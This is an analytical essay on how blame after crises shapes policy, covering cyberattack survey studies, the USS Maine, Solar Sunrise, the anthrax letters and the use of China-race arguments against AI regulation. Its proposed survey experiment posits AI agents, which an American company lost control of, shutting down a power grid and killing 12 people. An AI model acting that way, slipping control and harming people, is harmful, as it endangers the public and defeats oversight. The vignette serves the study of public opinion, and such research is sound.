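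Exposure to news reports of a cyberattack increased support for strict cybersecurity regulation. People who saw reports of a lethal attack tended to support requiring the government to warn citizens about cyberattacks, while those who saw reports of a nonlethal attack were more supportive of oversight policies. Snider and colleagues conclude that the attacks increased support for regulation by making people feel more threatened. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because researchers can randomly assign which news report people see but not how threatened they feel.

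The experiment shows why a test of blame has to keep the harm constant. It also shows that "regulation" can mean several things, since some of the policies limited citizens' privacy and civil liberties and would not necessarily count as restriction.

Kostyuk and Wayne (2021), in *The Microfoundations of State Cybersecurity*, exposed people to different types of data breach, then measured how much risk they perceived, how they behaved online and which national cybersecurity policies they supported. They wanted to understand why people say they are very worried about cybersecurity but do little to protect themselves. A similar gap can also arise in surveys about policy, since someone who supports a strict law in a questionnaire may do nothing to help it pass.

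Cyberattacks can also make people angry with their own government. In *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022) name three political effects: lower trust in the government, demands for military action, and support for giving up civil liberties. The demands for military action fit the expectation that people who blame an enemy want to respond with force. The lower trust suggests that they may also blame their government for failing to protect them.

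Ryan Shandler, who worked on several of these studies, has also examined how people respond to the uncertainty surrounding cyberattacks. In an article published by Georgia Tech, he argued that voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack. He wanted officials to tell the public more and to treat people as having a stake in the decision. If voters are this selective, a government that names a foreign culprit cannot assume they will support whatever it does next.

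A news report in a laboratory or an online survey is also much less frightening than a real attack, and scholars have questioned whether results from these experiments apply outside them. Researchers can interview people just after a real incident, but they cannot choose the culprit or the amount of harm.

### An experiment that varies only the blame

Snider and colleagues varied how much harm an attack did, and Kostyuk and Wayne varied the type of breach. To test the claim about blame directly, researchers would need to hold the harm constant and vary only who was responsible. Telling people that AI is a race with China would not be enough, because that would test the effect of rivalry rather than blame for a particular event.

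Researchers could have every participant read that AI agents had shut down a regional power grid for two days and that 12 people had died, then randomly assign each participant one of four endings.

| Who is to blame | Ending of the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | Investigators have not identified the cause |
| A rival | Chinese intelligence built the agents and carried out the attack |
| The maker | An American company ignored a warning and lost control of its agents |
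| Both | Chinese intelligence hijacked an American company's agents after the company ignored a warning |

Participants would then answer separate questions about whether they supported more public money for AI development and a licensing law for AI companies. The researchers could also ask about a ban on Chinese models. A final question would check whom participants actually blamed, because some would not believe the story.

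The double-blame group is the most interesting because it shows whether blaming China weakens the effect of blaming the company. In an invented example, 50% of people support a licensing law when nobody is to blame, 50% when China is to blame and 65% when the American company is. If the two kinds of blame did not affect each other, support in the double-blame group should also be 65%. If it were only 55%, blaming China as well would have cancelled two-thirds of the effect of blaming the company. Statisticians call this an interaction. A result like this would support the worry that a foreign enemy protects domestic companies from blame.

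The experiment would have to be fairly large. When support is close to 50%, researchers need about 3.92 ÷ *d*² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 people per group. An interaction of the same size requires twice as many per group, or roughly 3,100 people across all four groups. With the Israeli study's sample of 1,022, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more between two groups, or interactions of about 18 points or more.

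Even in a large sample, people might be responding to intent rather than nationality, because in these stories the Chinese government acts on purpose and the American company is careless. The researchers could separate the two by adding a version in which a Chinese company loses control of its agents by accident. Comparing responses to the Chinese and American companies' accidents would also address Schneier's question about whether the Hugging Face breach would have become an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

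Ordinary voters do not write budgets or licensing laws, so a second sample should consist of officials and legislative staff. They are harder to recruit in large numbers, and many would already have firm views about China and AI. The researchers should ask about those views before showing the story, to see whether naming a culprit changes anyone's mind or mainly gives people another reason to support what they already wanted.

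## When the blame is wrong or disputed

Outside experiments that assign blame at random, people decide whom to blame, and many already know what policy they want. Those who have long wanted a weapons programme are quick to believe that an enemy caused the crisis, and those who have long wanted stricter rules are quick to believe that the technology's makers did. If so, their policy preferences shape whom they blame, and the claim that blame shapes the response has cause and effect reversed.

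Reverse causation, in which the response people already favor shapes whom they blame, could explain much of the record so far. Strauss had championed the hydrogen bomb for more than four years before he called a Japanese fishing boat a Soviet spy ship. Bessent was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions months before he blamed a Chinese model for the attack on France. Reverse causation also explains why people with the same evidence so often name different culprits.

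Mistaken attributions offer a test of whether blame drives policy. If it does, correcting the blame should change the policy. If the policy came first, its supporters should keep it and find another justification. The test works only if the correction comes before the decision is final and policymakers believe it.

### Framing contests

In a framing contest, political actors compete over which explanation of a crisis people accept. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) argue in *Crisis exploitation* that officials and their critics both use a crisis to escape blame, gain political support and advance the policies they stand for. Some call the event an unfortunate incident that requires no change. Others treat it as a grave threat to existing arrangements worth defending, or as proof that those arrangements have failed and should be replaced.

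In a crisis, people dispute both whether office-holders should lose their jobs and whether policy should change. Blaming a foreign culprit helps office-holders defend their jobs, even if they don't want to build anything, because an enemy's attack looks less like their own failure. Boin and colleagues compared 15 crises to find out what affects the outcomes of these disputes, but they regarded the comparison as exploratory.

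The theory supports the objection, since it assumes that people pick explanations to suit their purposes. But people wouldn't fight over an explanation that had no effect. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. In any crisis, 35 want a build-up and so blame a rival, while another 35 want rules and so blame the technology's makers. The other 30 decide whom to blame from the evidence and vote accordingly. If the evidence points to a rival, the build-up wins by 65 to 35, and if it points to the makers, the rules win by the same margin. Blame can therefore decide the outcome even when reverse causation explains most members' positions.

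### When it pays to accuse someone

Governments also decide whether to accuse anyone. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker first decides whether to attack. After an attack, the victim either blames the attacker publicly or stays silent.

An attacker is vulnerable to blame if an accusation would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage the attacker's standing abroad. Accusing an attacker that isn't vulnerable achieves nothing and makes the victim look weak. Staying silent is also risky, since the public may ask why the government is doing nothing.

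A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always accuses it. If it knows the attacker is invulnerable, it accuses only when it would lose more by staying silent than by making a failed accusation. A victim that does not know relies on its estimate, *v*, of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. Let *g* be its gain from a successful accusation, *C* its loss from a failed one and *n* its loss from silence. Accusing is worth *gv* − *C*(1 − *v*) on average and silence is worth −*n*, so the victim should accuse when *v* is greater than (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*).

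The game can end in peace, in an attack that the victim tolerates, or in an attack followed by blame. The main result is that a victim may rationally tolerate an attack even when it knows who was responsible. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which did not blame Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility there. Better attribution does not necessarily deter attacks, because an invulnerable attacker has nothing to fear from being identified.

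If *g* is 20, *C* is 30 and *n* is 10 (all invented figures), the victim should accuse when it believes there is more than a 40% chance that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger makes silence more damaging and raises *n* to 25, the threshold falls to 10%.

Edwards and colleagues leave out both accusations that the victim knows to be false and any benefit an accusation brings to the victim's domestic policies. To see how strong the objection could be with such a benefit included, suppose an accusation also helps the government pass a budget it already wanted, which is worth *b* whether or not the accusation hurts the attacker. The threshold becomes (*C* − *n* − *b*) ÷ (*g* + *C*). With *n* back at 10, a benefit of 10 halves the threshold to 20%, and a benefit of 20 reduces it to zero.

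Comparisons of historical cases can overstate how much blame shapes policy. A government that intends to do nothing has good reason to keep quiet, so public accusations will tend to come from governments that are ready to act. Strong policies would then follow blame more often than they follow silence, even if the blame had no effect.

### The *Maine*

The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on the night of 15 February 1898, killing about 260 of its crew. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans wanted their government to intervene.

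Before anyone had examined the wreck of the USS *Maine*, Navy Secretary John Long noticed that people's views on Cuba influenced their views on the explosion. According to *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976), those who wanted the United States to stay out were convinced that it was an accident, while those who favoured intervention were just as convinced that Spain had sunk the ship. Long's observation is only one man's impression, but it closely fits reverse causation, in which the response people already want shapes whom they blame.

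Philip Alger, the Navy's leading expert on explosives, told a Washington newspaper that no known mine or torpedo could set off a ship's magazine from outside. He thought investigators should look first at coal bunker fires, which had nearly destroyed another American ship. Theodore Roosevelt, who had long wanted a bigger fleet, was furious. In *Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt to Captain Charles O'Neil*, he complained that Alger "happens to take the Spanish side" and had implied that the Navy was at fault.

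Roosevelt was worried because he had heard that the Speaker of the House, Thomas Reed, and the chairman of the Senate's naval committee, Eugene Hale, thought the disaster proved that the country must stop building battleships. He wrote to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge that even the best navies had accidents, which were as inevitable as losses in war. He evidently feared that the cause of the explosion would change other people's views of the fleet, though it did not change his own. Within weeks of the explosion, politicians had connected maker blame with a halt to building, as the claim predicts.

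A naval court of inquiry concluded in March that a mine had caused the explosion. The court accepted testimony from the captain and his officers that they had followed every precaution, which left only an outside cause. The court did not say who had laid the mine. In *President William McKinley's Message to Congress on Cuba*, delivered on 11 April, the president acknowledged this but argued that the ship's loss, "by whatever exterior cause", showed that conditions in Cuba were intolerable. Spain could be at fault for failing to protect a visiting ship even if Cuban rebels had attacked it, and only an accident on board would clear Spain completely.

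Congress authorised the use of force later that month. *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* (Cox, 2018) gives the votes as 311 to 6 in the House and 42 to 35 in the Senate. The resolution gave Congress a reason for war that predated the explosion, describing the ship's destruction as the culmination of more than three years of abhorrent conditions in Cuba (The American Presidency Project).

Historians disagree about how much the public's anger mattered. Some think Congress and the public pushed McKinley into war, while others think he had his own reasons to intervene, according to an introduction to his *Message to Congress Requesting a Declaration of War with Spain*. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, judges that the loss of the ship probably made war inevitable, especially after the court blamed a mine.

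The effect on shipbuilding is easier to overstate. In March, before the court had reported, Congress voted $50 million for emergency defence spending. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Assistant Secretary of the Navy*, about $30 million went to the Navy, chiefly for auxiliary ships, ammunition and coal. The regular naval budget then added 16 destroyers, three battleships and over a dozen torpedo boats. But Congress had been enlarging the fleet throughout the 1890s and had authorised three battleships in 1896, so the destroyers, which were the Navy's first, are better evidence of a change.

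Relative weakness does not explain this build-up, though it explained the nuclear cases at least as well as blame did. According to the notes to *Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt to Secretary of the Navy John D. Long*, the commander of Spain's fleet calculated that his country's available forces in the West Indies would have 49% of the tonnage of the American forces. The United States increased its spending even though it was ahead, probably because it was preparing to fight.

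Soon after the USS Maine exploded in 1898, Spanish investigators concluded that a coal fire had set off the ship's magazine, but the American press ignored them. A second American inquiry in 1911 again blamed a mine, though it put the mine in a different place. In the 1970s, Admiral Hyman Rickover commissioned a study that blamed an internal explosion, most likely started by burning coal. The engineers he hired found none of the hull damage they would expect from a mine.

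Fahey is certain that the explosion on the *Maine* was internal and thinks a coal fire likely caused it. Only a steel wall an eighth of an inch thick separated the coal from the shells, and nobody had inspected that bunker for almost 12 hours. Cox also thinks a mine is highly unlikely but is less sure that a coal fire was the cause. Members of both American boards had experience of bunker fires and rejected that explanation. Some analysis also suggests that the ship's coal was less prone to ignite than Rickover's team assumed.

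Rickover published his correction 78 years after the war, too late to test whether different blame would have changed the policy. The case still supports causation in both directions between blame and policy. Roosevelt and the people Long described seem to have chosen a culprit to fit their policy, but the effort to discredit Alger suggests that the choice of culprit could still sway Congress. Fahey adds that the Navy afterwards had little incentive to blame an accident, because doing so would have exposed flaws in its ships and put its funding at risk.

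### Solar Sunrise and the anthrax letters

A much faster correction followed a series of intrusions into unclassified American military computer systems in February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the hackers' traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, after the Solaris operating system the hackers had exploited.

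Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had coached them. The three had used a publicly known flaw that the military had failed to fix on many machines.

The correction removed any reason to punish Iraq for the intrusions. In the terms of the cyber blame model, a third party could have provoked a conflict between two governments, and good detective work prevented it. (The United States did bomb Iraq that December, but over weapons inspections.)

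The US government went ahead with defensive policy anyway. In May President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, and in December the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks. The task force later also took on offensive work and became one of the predecessors of US Cyber Command, so it contributed to acceleration in the long run.

These measures probably survived Iraq's exoneration because the intrusions had revealed a weakness that mattered whoever exploited it. If teenagers could break in, a hostile government presumably could too. The Pentagon had already learned a similar lesson in June 1997, when government hackers posing as an enemy broke into military networks during an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Investigators also soon began tracing a longer series of intrusions, Moonlight Maze, to Russia, which gave the new task force a foreign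 threat to address. The measures' survival makes it harder to argue that Iraq's supposed guilt caused them. But it is not good evidence of reverse causation either, because nothing suggests that officials accused Iraq in order to get a task force.

The anthrax letters of 2001 had a longer-lasting effect on spending. Someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the weeks after the September 11 attacks, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Early suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq, although investigators soon began to look for a source inside the United States. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to roughly $4 billion the next year. In August 2008 the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself the month before. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found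 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. After the FBI's announcement, the government tightened the screening of people who work with the most dangerous germs, apparently in response, but spending stayed in the billions. The case is weak evidence for causation in either direction, because fear of terrorism after September 11 would have raised biodefence spending even without a foreign suspect.

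### Why a programme can outlive its first justification

Blame may have mattered to the decision to start a programme even if the programme continues after the blame is corrected, because stopping a programme is a different decision from starting one.

A government that starts a programme because it wrongly blames a rival may continue it after learning the truth. Suppose the programme costs 60 units to set up and 20 to run. It is worth 100 if the rival is attacking and 40 if not, since some of what it produces is useful anyway. A government that blames the rival will spend 80 to gain 100. If it had known the rival was innocent, it would not have spent 80 to gain 40. But if it learns this only after setting up the programme, it will continue, because spending the remaining 20 still gains it 40.

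The fear that Fuchs had given Moscow a head start on the hydrogen bomb helped to speed up the American programme, but the physicists kept working on it after they found that the design he knew about would fail.

Programmes also acquire defenders, including contractors, laboratory staff and the members of Congress who represent them. If the original accusation proves false, these defenders can cite another threat to justify continuing, and they can usually find one. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, for example, helped supporters of American nerve gas just as the yellow rain evidence was being discredited. But the nerve gas programme predated the yellow rain accusation, so its survival is better evidence of reverse causation than the survival of biodefence spending is.

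Officials have their own reasons not to correct the record. Withdrawing an accusation can damage a government's reputation, as a failed accusation does in the cyber model, and it may help the accused country. If nobody in power wants to announce a correction, the people whose minds it would change may never hear it.

The timing of a correction therefore matters more than its accuracy. Corrections are most informative when they come before a government has spent money or started a war, and Solar Sunrise is the only one of these cases that comes close. What people wanted before the event is better evidence on reverse causation, where the response they want shapes whom or what they blame. Roosevelt's earlier campaign for a larger fleet is thus better evidence of his motives than the 1976 study.

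### AI companies and the race with China

Corrections do little to help judge the argument that the United States must not regulate AI because doing so would make it lose to China. The argument is about a continuing rivalry, so no investigation of a single event can settle it. But there are records of who made the argument, when, and what they wanted.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The blame clearly fell on the company that made the technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg warned of a competitive threat from Chinese companies and argued that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let them get ahead. China had no part in the scandal, but Chinese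 competition gave him an argument against some of the rules that might follow.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models before their release. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it targeted large models without considering how people used them. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

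Officials made similar arguments. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, even though Congress was worried about China.

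In one case, a policy came before the event used to justify it. Trump promised during his campaign to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released its powerful R1 model the same day, and Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right. Whether or not revoking the order was right, R1 cannot have been the original reason for it.

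Companies have also invoked the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies appealed to American leadership, and each supported a policy that suited its business. We would expect this under reverse causation, where the policy a company prefers shapes how it describes the rivalry.

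An argument can be sincere even when it serves the interests of the person making it. People who believe that AI will decide the balance of power are more likely to found AI companies, invest in them or advise governments about them. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy toward China. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, which is hard to explain if they had talked about China only to avoid restraint.

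The competition is also real. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues from this that a lead gained by abandoning safety rules would not last. But an American official could look at the same figures and have good reason to worry about falling behind. Abiri accepts that AI poses national security challenges and disputes only the remedy.

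It is less clear what China is racing toward. Transformer points out that the country's main AI strategy focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. An American company could therefore be right that China is a serious competitor but wrong that a safety test would give China a decisive victory. Officials who believe the first claim may not examine the second, especially when a company with much more technical knowledge tells them both are true.

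This evidence supports reverse causation more strongly than the *Maine* does, because companies stood to gain from the policy and used the same argument in disputes that China had not caused. It does not show that the argument was only an excuse, or that it changed many votes. A fairer test would be rules that bound American and Chinese developers equally, with inspections to check compliance. A company that sincerely feared losing its lead would have much less reason to oppose such rules, and one that had used China as an excuse would have to find another objection.
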